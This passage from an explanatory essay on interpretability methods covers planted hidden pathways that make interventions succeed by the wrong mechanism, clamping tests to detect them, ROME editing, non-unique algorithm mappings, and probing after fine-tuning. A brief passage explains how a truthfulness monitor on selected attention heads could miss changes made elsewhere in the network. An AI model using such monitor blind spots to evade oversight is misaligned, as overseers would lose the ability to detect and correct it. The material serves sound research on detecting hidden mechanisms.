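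Some hidden pathways affect the answer only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the network, along with a context value, c, that raises C's score. With natural activations, C can win only if c exceeds 1.25. After the intervention in case 1, u₃ adds 0.5 to C's score, so C wins once c exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested only low values of c would see the expected answer and miss the change. Testing every context is impossible in practice, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and trying several contexts.

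### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In a real network, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway, so nobody can test a method for detecting those interventions. Liu and Chen (2026) address this problem by planting hidden pathways in their September preprint, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, using GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

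A planted unit reads the input x of a later MLP layer along a direction u and computes

a = relu(u·x − b)

where b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. If the highest value were 4.0 and b were 4.2 (invented numbers), the unit would be zero on every benchmark prompt, but an intervention that pushed u·x to 5 would give a = 0.8. Each configuration contains 24 such units. They act on the answer in one of four ways:

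- Silent pathways add new units that write directly to the scores.
- Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within the range it has on the benchmark prompts, so that only the combination is unusual.

The two main tasks use simple pairs of prompts. In one, the network chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off. If the answer changed back, they counted the intervention as a wrong-mechanism success.

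They also trained DAS on networks that contained the pathways. In all four models, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task came mostly through silent, hijack or distributed pathways. With silent pathways in GPT-2, DAS succeeded on 91.2% of pairs, and in 90.2% of those successes the planted units supplied most of the margin. High interchange accuracy therefore does not reliably rule out hidden pathways, although the 4.2% in the earlier dispute might suggest otherwise.

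The result depends on how easily DAS can find the original mechanism. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen. The planted units also have large effects. For most of them, exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation shifts the logit difference by about 3. The experiment shows what a search does when a convenient shortcut exists, but it doesn't measure how often training creates one.

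### Distance and clamping

An obvious way to look for hidden pathways is to measure how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen compared this with a test they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), which intervenes a second time. The procedure is:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final position on natural prompts that produce the same answer as the intervention. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
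2. Repeat the intervention, clamping every neuron to its range. A neuron above the range gets the highest allowed value, and one below it gets the lowest.
3. Measure how much of the margin in favour of the answer disappears, and divide it by the median natural margin.

Suppose the intervention produces "are" with a margin of 5, clamping reduces the margin to 1, and natural prompts have a median margin of 4. HPC is then (5 − 1)/4 = 1. A change that has no effect on later neurons gives an HPC of 0, however far it moves the activation.

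The table shows the range of scores across models and tasks for distinguishing successes that use the wrong mechanism from genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives scores for a variant that projects each later layer's activations onto a local approximation of that layer's natural activations before clamping.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
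|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance scored below chance on the pronoun task for every model and pathway, so the wrong-mechanism successes lay closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, whereas the original mechanism often needs a larger change. The strength of the planted units probably contributes, and a weaker pathway might need a larger change too. A more basic flaw is that distance also rises for harmless changes. In a separate synthetic network, distance measures set to catch 90% of pernicious cases also flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones.

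Grant and colleagues proposed a better check, which adds the unnatural part of the altered activation to natural activations and tests whether the output changes. It flagged only 4% of harmless cases in the synthetic network, but its scores in the language models ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, too erratic to rely on.

Clamping works well for the first three kinds of pathway, partly because of how the test was designed. For silent pathways, the natural range is zero, so clamping is almost the same as switching the planted units off. Liu and Chen treat those results as a sanity check. In-range pathways are the real test, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Projection raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. On Qwen's pronoun task, projection scored 0.48, and no method they tried was reliably better than chance.

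In the four-input network, clamping would expose case 1, because u₃ has to return to zero and the score drops with it. But in case 2, all three units exactly match a natural class A state, so no test applied to them could detect anything unusual.

The scores are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of successes through the wrong mechanism fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the score for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76, so they report averages over many configurations.

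### What happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the same four models with no planted pathways. They also added the two-name task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than one median natural margin. For whole-activation patching, mean-difference patching, DAS, and DAS mixed with a random direction, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

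Liu and Chen also ran a restricted version of DAS that cannot use the direction ordinary DAS finds or the directions along which activations vary most. If those directions contain the original signal, any success must come from somewhere else. When they excluded one direction of greatest variation in Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of the successes was suspicious. They think the original signal extends beyond the excluded directions, which fits the view of Wu and colleagues that networks spread information widely.

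The results differed in Qwen, where about 30% of restricted successes on the verb task were suspicious (49 of 154 with one direction of greatest variation excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded). The counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 on the pronoun task, and there were none on the task with two names. All the suspicious cases came from interventions at the final token and involved normally active neurons that had left their usual range.

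Liu and Chen call these only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because the pathways weren't planted and can't be switched off to check. Clamping may also make later layers compensate, which would make a decision look more dependent on the clamped neurons than it was. About two-thirds of the candidates on the two tasks remained suspicious under one version of the test with projection, and about half under another.

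The low figures for standard interventions are evidence only against pathways that push individual neurons out of range. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the silent, hijack and distributed kinds, but at most 2.6% for the in-range kind. It also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it could miss a hidden pathway through attention heads. In the two largest models, it covers only about half of the later layers.

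### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues try to prevent the problem during the search. They add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, that pulls the altered activation towards a target:

L = ½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½cos(ĥ, t)

Here t is the average of natural activations that have the variable values the intervention is meant to produce, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The total loss is the ordinary DAS loss plus this penalty multiplied by a weight. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty weight reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy.

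A modified version applies the penalty only along the directions that carry the variables. In a synthetic task with ten classes, it cut the earth mover's distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. On classes left out of the search, accuracy tended to be lower when divergence during training was greater (R² = 0.73 across 30 runs). This is some evidence that the penalty leads to directions that generalise better, though only in small synthetic networks.

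As Grant and colleagues acknowledge, the penalty reduces every kind of divergence and does not specifically target hidden pathways. Interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism can produce activations closer to natural ones than those that succeed through the right mechanism, so a smaller distance does not guarantee the right mechanism. The penalty can also pull the search towards an activation that does not produce the intended answer. For class A in the four-input network, its target t would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint that scores zero, although the DAS loss would pull the search away from that point.

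Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in the later layers, an approach they tested only in GPT-2. On the pronoun task with planted silent, hijack or distributed pathways, the penalty lowered the success rate of ordinary DAS from 94–98% to 87–89%. The share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. When both the original mechanism and a planted pathway were available, the penalty made the search favour the original mechanism, with little loss in success rate.

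When the search was restricted so that the original route was not available, the penalty made success less common, most of all with hijack pathways, where the rate fell from 66% to 17%. But 92 to 100% of the remaining successes still came mainly through the planted units. A researcher who searches in the wrong part of a network may therefore still find a direction that works, even with the penalty.

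## Does a successful intervention or edit identify the mechanism?

Even if an intervention keeps every activation within the natural distribution and the network behaves as predicted, the result may fit several explanations of how the original network works. Researchers have used weight edits, for example, both to change a fact and to test where the network stores it.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

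Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as the city of the Space Needle. In their method, causal tracing, the researcher corrupts the subject's tokens with random noise and then puts back one clean activation, at one token and one layer. The indirect effect of the restored activation is

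IE = P(answer, with noise and one activation restored) − P(answer, with noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token the effect of MLP layers peaked at 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention layers. The team also froze the MLP outputs there in their corrupted state. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that those layers act through later MLP layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject as the network reads the end of its name. (As Zhang and Nanda found, this peak is much weaker when researchers swap words instead of adding noise.)

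They then tested the conclusion by editing weights. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats the second matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value v, which carries facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the layer's activation over short texts ending in "Space Needle", which gives the key k\*. Gradient descent then finds a value v\* that makes the network answer "Paris" while barely changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

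Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how keys vary in Wikipedia text, and it helps to limit the damage to other memories.

For example, if W and C are both the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 1) and v\* = (3, 1), then W returns (1, 1) for k\* before the edit. Λ is (2, 0)/2 = (1, 0), and Ŵ has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), so it returns (3, 1) as intended. The key (1, −1) is perpendicular to k\*, so its value stays the same. The key (1, 0) overlaps with k\*, so its value changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0).

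On a standard set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so ROME's success rate is weak evidence of where the network stores facts. Meng and colleagues put more weight on a harder test, in which ROME's edits also worked on paraphrases and left other subjects unaffected, while rival methods achieved only one or the other.

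### Where tracing points and where editing works

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, an edit to that layer should work especially well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit. They measured success by the rewrite score, the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

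(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, facts with a larger tracing effect had slightly lower rewrite scores (correlation −0.13). In most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect as a predictor raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages make the result look more clear-cut than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict among the other layers. The experiments with other editing methods are better evidence. Across four methods and five editing problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative for the problem that most resembles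 it, in which the edited network had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing layers 4–9 could change them. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. A successful edit supports that conjecture, but if any middle layer could store the fact, editing one successfully cannot show which layer originally held it.

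Hase and colleagues reply that causal tracing and editing answer different questions, and they do not reject tracing. Tracing concerns which activations carry a fact while the original network processes a prompt, and editing concerns which weights a researcher can change to get a different answer. This seems right, and it means that a poor correlation with edit success does not refute a tracing result, nor does a successful edit confirm one. The second point matters because Meng and colleagues had presented ROME partly as a test of their tracing hypothesis.

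### Editing heads chosen at random

A better test compares an edit at the proposed location with an equally good edit somewhere else. Wang and Veitch (2025) did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They began with an existing method that trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones. The method selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a vector to each head's output, pointing from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. They scored the model's written answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness. Editing the 16 selected heads produced clearly higher scores than editing random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

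This looks like strong evidence for the selected heads, and it even includes a control. But the probes and the added vectors came from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe may also have received a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each location. They trained the model to prefer true answers, but let the training change a layer's output r only through the chosen heads:

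r_new = r + ⟨a, o⟩ Σ W_h b_h

The sum runs over the chosen heads, o contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream, and training sets a and b_h. Editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training that could use every head, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched the training that could use every head, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

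We can use these numbers to estimate how strongly a successful edit supports a location. Suppose an edit at the true location always succeeds, and an edit elsewhere succeeds 5 times out of 24. A success at one head then multiplies the odds that it is the true location by 24/5, or 4.8. If all 1,024 heads were equally likely at the start, that head's probability would rise from about 0.1% to about 0.5%. For sets of 16, a success is even weaker evidence because random choices often succeed. Wang and Veitch's conclusion that successful edits provide "little to no evidence" of location is fair for this behaviour in this model.

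However, their edits are less local than the number of heads suggests. The strength of each edit, ⟨a, o⟩, depends on all 32 heads in the layer, and a single head can write to the residual stream in 128 dimensions. Later layers receive only the resulting sum. The experiment therefore shows that a change can be introduced through many different heads, but it shows much less about what those heads do in the original network. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers rather than by what it writes. These heads may therefore have some special connection with truthfulness, though Wang and Veitch do not regard this as rigorous evidence either.

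### What it means for a network to run an algorithm

A full explanation needs an algorithm as well as a location. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network counts as running a given algorithm. It requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Changing an activation and then applying the map should give the same result as applying the map first and then making the matching change in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy, the score used with distributed alignment search, measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same output after matching interventions.

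Consider XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs A and B is 1. At least two simple algorithms compute it:

| | First variable | Second variable | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | p = A OR B | q = NOT (A AND B) | p AND q |
| Algorithm 2 | r = A AND NOT B | s = B AND NOT A | r OR s |

The algorithms agree on all four inputs, so we cannot tell from their outputs which one a network uses. But they respond differently to interventions. On the input (0, 0), setting either r or s to 1 changes the output of algorithm 2 to 1. In algorithm 1, p is 0 on this input, so changing q has no effect. Interventions might therefore reveal which algorithm the network runs.

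In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR perfectly. They searched it in two directions.

They first searched for circuits by testing every subset of neurons and connections with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to assign logic gates to the neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in all.

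They started with the two algorithms in the table and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates made no clear further difference. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

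We learn little about interventions on activations from the largest of these counts, because Méloux and colleagues assigned logic gates by comparing activations with gate values on ordinary inputs, without changing any neuron's value. Some of the 159 mappings may also be compatible with one another. If the first hidden layer computes a value and passes it to the second, a researcher could correctly find it in both. It is more troubling that two different algorithms passed the interventional test in the same network. Each mapping correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on its own neurons, so neither is simply false. A perfect score for one algorithm therefore doesn't rule out that the network also fits the other.

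Méloux and colleagues report that, in these experiments, preferring simpler or sparser explanations was not enough to single out one of those that passed.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search usually allows only linear maps between activations and variables, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, provided that five assumptions hold:

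1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, as finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

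The second and third assumptions suggest why such a map can exist. If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and write the algorithm's variables into chosen coordinates. When a researcher swaps one of those variables, the inverse map has to return an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer, and such an activation exists under the third assumption. The map can therefore perform the algorithm's computation itself, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that the altered activations would be natural.

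Their experiments show that similar maps can be learned in practice. For the task with two names, they tried to align Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million weights with a simple algorithm that first works out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. A non-linear map reached 100% interchange accuracy on held-out prompts even when the models had random weights. Models with random weights cannot do the task, which violates the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

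Linear maps gave a more sensible result. In the largest model, they came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and they improved roughly in step with the model's own success at the task. A comparison with random networks would therefore have counted against the non-linear map and in favour of the linear one. Non-linear maps did not always succeed. On another task, comparing pairs of vectors, accuracy for one algorithm stayed around 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their map.

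Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the triviality but assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are not encoded this way. The same problem arose with probes, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Researchers who claim that a network implements an algorithm should therefore state which type of map they allowed.

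### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues classify interpretability claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It distinguishes associations (A and B occur together), interventions (changing A changes B) and counterfactuals (for this particular input, changing A would have changed B). The following pairs restate their case studies in these terms.

| Experiment | Claim it supports | Stronger claim that needs more evidence |
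|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer | Refusal can be read from the layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing a layer's activations changes the refusal rate | Intervening there affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
| Patching a set of components shifts the output | The set is sufficient to shift it, on average | The network needs this set, or no other set would work |
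| Adding a vector makes the model more polite | The vector gives some control over politeness | The model has a separate internal variable for politeness |

For a claim of necessity, they want evidence that ablating the components would have changed the output for a specific input, and a statement of what else was held fixed. A claim of uniqueness needs a separate search for alternative pathways. The edits to random heads in Alpaca were such a search and revealed alternatives.

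Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about the simplest ones, because a researcher can run the same prompt through the same frozen network twice, with and without an intervention, and compare the results. A doctor can't do this with a patient, who can't be both treated and untreated at once. However, the comparison does not settle whether the altered activation stands for a human concept, such as the harmfulness of a request, or whether a different explanation would have predicted the same output.

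That second problem is identifiability. In the paper's terms, evidence often identifies only an equivalence class, a group of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For the small XOR network, the class contains at least two algorithms. A researcher who has tested only one of them can report that it fits, but needs further evidence to call it the network's algorithm.

### Which interventions does a score cover?

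A score can also mislead if a paper leaves out how the researcher chose the interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes every such score as an average

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where Y is the result of one test, on a scale from 0 to 1, X is an input drawn from a stated distribution, and I is an intervention drawn from another stated distribution. A change to either distribution changes the claim.

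Asiaee demonstrates this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Several compression methods kept only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer, and each smaller network served as a proposed explanation of the full one. In each test, Asiaee took two images and, with probability p for each retained unit, replaced the unit's activation on one image with its activation on the other. Fidelity is the share of tests in which the full and compressed networks predicted the same digit after matching replacements.

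| Compression method | Units kept | Fidelity, p = 0.5 | Fidelity, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 256 | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Merge units with learned maps | 256 | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Remove units at random | 256 | 0.521 | 0.954 |
| Remove the units that vary least | 128 | 0.493 | 0.917 |
| Merge units with learned maps | 128 | 0.483 | 0.956 |

A researcher who set a threshold of 0.90 would accept all five explanations at p = 0.1 and reject all five at p = 0.5. On average, the intervention swaps about 26 of the 256 units at p = 0.1 and 128 at p = 0.5. Swapping half the units produces an even mixture of two images' activations, which may lie well outside the natural distribution. If so, some of the drop in fidelity reflects how the two networks handle unnatural states, and is weaker evidence about how well the smaller one explains ordinary processing.

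The other part of Asiaee's method deals with statistical error. If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the true average lies within

±√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is ±0.019. But researchers often look at results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear, and the guarantee does not cover this. A version that remains valid however often they look gives ±0.046 for the same 5,000 tests. With that margin, the small difference between the two methods at 128 units and p = 0.5 could easily be chance, although the merging method is ahead at p = 0.1. Asiaee also uses a tighter interval that takes account of how much the scores vary, which reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

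Precision does not make an explanation unique. Asiaee tested five circuits in GPT-2 small for the task with two names, ranging from 3 to 13 heads. When Asiaee patched their activations into corrupted prompts, the circuits recovered an average of 95.9 to 97.2% of the original behaviour. All five passed a 95% threshold with the tighter interval, so the test does not determine which is the best account of the network. The test also limits each prompt's score to between 0 and 1, so a circuit that overshoots the original behaviour gets a perfect score on that prompt. Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation, not identification.

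### Prediction and control without uniqueness

Some researchers reply that an explanation does not have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously. They cite Wu and colleagues, who defended distributed alignment search by arguing that its results still allow people to predict and manipulate a network. They also mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

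The XOR network is a simple example that supports this reply. Under algorithm 1, holding q at 1 turns XOR into OR, because the output becomes p AND 1, which equals A OR B. If the mapping for algorithm 1 has perfect interchange accuracy, patching the neurons for q from an input where q is 1 will have this effect, even though algorithm 2 also fits the network. Similarly, someone who only wants GPT-J to give a new answer can use ROME without knowing which layer held the old one.

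Joshi and colleagues object that success on one set of tests may not extend to another. They point to published cases in which edited facts reverted when researchers paraphrased the question, and steering vectors became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Explanations that fit every test so far may predict different results on the next one. Defenders of the pragmatic reply can limit their claims to the conditions researchers have tested, but those may not include the conditions that matter when people use the model.

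Some uses of a finding also depend on uniqueness, or at least on necessity. Suppose a company monitors the 16 selected heads in Alpaca to detect when the model stops being truthful. Wang and Veitch found that edits to other heads can change truthfulness just as effectively. The monitor could therefore miss a change elsewhere in the network, even though editing those 16 heads is an effective way to make the model more truthful.

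## What does a probe find after a network has been fine-tuned?

Companies keep fine-tuning their models, so a monitor built for one version of a network may soon have to work on the next. Researchers also fine-tune networks and probe them before and after to learn what the training did. In either case, a probe's score can change for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned.

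### Three explanations for a changed score

Suppose a linear probe tells grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with 80% accuracy in the original network and 88% in the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning may have taught the network some grammar. Alternatively, the network may already have had the information, and fine-tuning moved it to the token or layer the probe reads or made it easier for the probe to extract. The probes may also differ, because the researcher trained them on different sentences, applied them to a different token or layer, or initialized them with different random values. A fall in accuracy has the same three kinds of explanation.

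Fine-tuning can change how a network encodes information without removing it. Suppose the original network's activation is (1, 0) for every grammatical sentence and (−1, 0) for every ungrammatical one, and the probe reads the first coordinate. If fine-tuning changes these activations to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the old probe gives every sentence a score of zero, but a new probe that reads the second coordinate is always right. If fine-tuning changes both activations to (0, 0), no probe can tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

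Researchers can distinguish some of these cases by comparing a frozen probe trained on the original network with a new probe trained on the fine-tuned network.

| What fine-tuning did to the property | Old probe on the new network | New probe on the new network |
|---|---|---|
| Left it in place | Same score | Same score |
| Moved it | Lower | Same score |
| Removed it, or left it in a form the probe cannot read | Lower | Lower |
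| Added it, or made it easier to read | May not change | Higher |

Another advantage of the old probe is that it is not retrained, so differences in probe training cannot explain its result. For the new probe, the researcher has to use the same layer, token, data and settings in both networks, and repeat the training from several random starting points.

Neither probe shows which aspect of the fine-tuning changed the score. To find out, the researcher can fine-tune another copy of the original network on an unrelated task, for the same number of steps, and probe it too. If the second copy's score changes just as much, further training in general probably caused the change in the first.

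### Gains and losses in BERT

Early studies mostly trained a new probe on each network. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on several tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable and whether a film review is positive. They then trained linear probes to detect, among other things, whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence.

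A probe takes one vector per sentence. Mosbach and colleagues tried two: the activation at the special opening token and the average activation across all tokens. Fine-tuning trains the network to put its answer at the opening token. The table shows the change in the probe's accuracy at detecting swapped words, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

| Network | Grammar training, opening token | Grammar training, average | Sentiment training, opening token | Sentiment training, average |
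|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

After grammar training, probes on the opening token got better at detecting word order in all three networks, but most of the gain disappears when the probe reads the average. A probe on the average in the *original* network also did about as well as one on the opening token after fine-tuning. Most of the information was therefore already there, spread over the other tokens, and fine-tuning seems to have gathered it in the opening token. RoBERTa's attention supports this explanation. In the last three layers, the opening token spread its attention over more of the sentence after grammar training. This attention changed much less when Mosbach and colleagues repeated the training with the average as the network's output.

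The losses after sentiment training are harder to explain. Mosbach and colleagues attached the original output layer for predicting hidden words to the fine-tuned networks. Predictions got worse, more so after sentiment training than after grammar training, and the damage came mainly from the last few layers. But the original output layer is in effect an old probe, so it would also do badly if the information had only moved. The new probes rule out a simple move, since a linear probe can follow the information to a new direction. However, they cannot detect information that has become non-linear, so Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the networks lost the information or kept it in that form.

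### How fine-tuning rearranges the labels

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) directly measured how the activations were arranged. Their method sorts labelled activations into clusters so that each cluster contains only one label and no two clusters overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, straight boundaries can separate the labels. A larger number of clusters means that the labels are more intermixed.

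In the smallest BERT model tested, which has two layers, the activations for parts of speech formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning on that task and 20 afterwards, but the accuracy of a small non-linear probe rose only from 90.76% to 91.67%. The probe could already handle the more complex arrangement, so it gained little from the simpler one. A linear probe would presumably have gained more, and a researcher who used one might have mistaken the simpler arrangement for new knowledge in the model.

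They also fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on different tasks and probed each version for the function of prepositions, such as whether "in" refers to a place or a time. The third column gives the average change in the distance from each of the 40 labels to its nearest neighbour.

| Fine-tuning task | Labels that moved away from their nearest neighbour | Average change in distance | Probe accuracy (%) |
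|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.75 |
| Preposition function | 40 | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| Preposition role, a similar task | 27 | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Part of speech | 0 | −1.68 | 83.24 |

Part-of-speech training gives all prepositions the same label, so it rewards the network for treating them alike. After this training, the probe's accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Zhou and Srikumar conclude that fine-tuning can inject or remove information, but they also report that straight boundaries could still separate all the preposition functions. The training therefore seems to have made the information harder to read rather than removed it, although boundaries that separate one set of examples may not work on new ones. Part-of-speech training is a poor stand-in for an unrelated task because it discourages the distinctions they probed for.

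In one case, fine-tuning a four-layer BERT to predict preposition function lowered a probe's accuracy on the same task from 86.26% to 85.08%. Before fine-tuning, the distances between labels in the training examples had a correlation of 0.82 with those in the test examples. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.44. Fine-tuning had apparently rearranged the training examples more than the test examples, so a probe fitted to the training examples worked less well on the test examples. Zhou and Srikumar draw no firm conclusion from this single exception, but the lower score does not necessarily mean that the network forgot the task.

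### The length of the training

Fine-tuning datasets differ greatly in size, which makes comparisons between tasks unreliable. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT on full datasets and on smaller samples of them. The table gives the change in how accurately a linear probe on the last layer detects swapped words. The probe's accuracy on the original network was 83.23%.

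| Fine-tuning task | Examples in full dataset | Full dataset | 7,000 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 8,500 | +6.22 | +6.09 | +4.85 |
| Film-review sentiment | 67,000 | −5.77 | −4.87 | −3.20 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 393,000 | −19.52 | −8.84 | −3.14 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 364,000 | −29.12 | −5.70 | −3.00 |

Fine-tuning on the full dataset of question pairs appears to lower the probe's accuracy five times as much as fine-tuning on the full sentiment dataset, leaving it at 54%, barely better than guessing. The drops are similar when each task uses 7,000 examples.

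Fine-tuning on a larger dataset gives a network more varied examples, but it also updates the weights more times. To separate these effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the full set of question pairs for one pass, then gave two other copies the same number of updates using only 7,000 or 2,500 examples. The probe scored 73.25% on the first network and within two points of that on the others. The number of updates therefore explains most of the effect of dataset size, so a control network trained on an unrelated task needs the same number of updates.

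They also suggest that the choice of task matters little once the datasets are equal in size, but their figures do not support this for grammar training. With 7,000 examples, grammar training raised the score by 6 points, while training on the other three tasks lowered it by 5 to 9.

Many networks are fine-tuned several times, and both the order and the size of the rounds can affect a probe's score. When BERT was fine-tuned on sentiment and then on grammar, or the reverse, the probe's score was close to the score after fine-tuning on the last task alone. But fine-tuning on 3,600 paraphrase examples did not undo the effect of the question pairs, which were a hundred times as numerous. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra recommends repeating an analysis at several points early and late in fine-tuning. This would show whether a probe's score changes steadily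 or rises and then falls.

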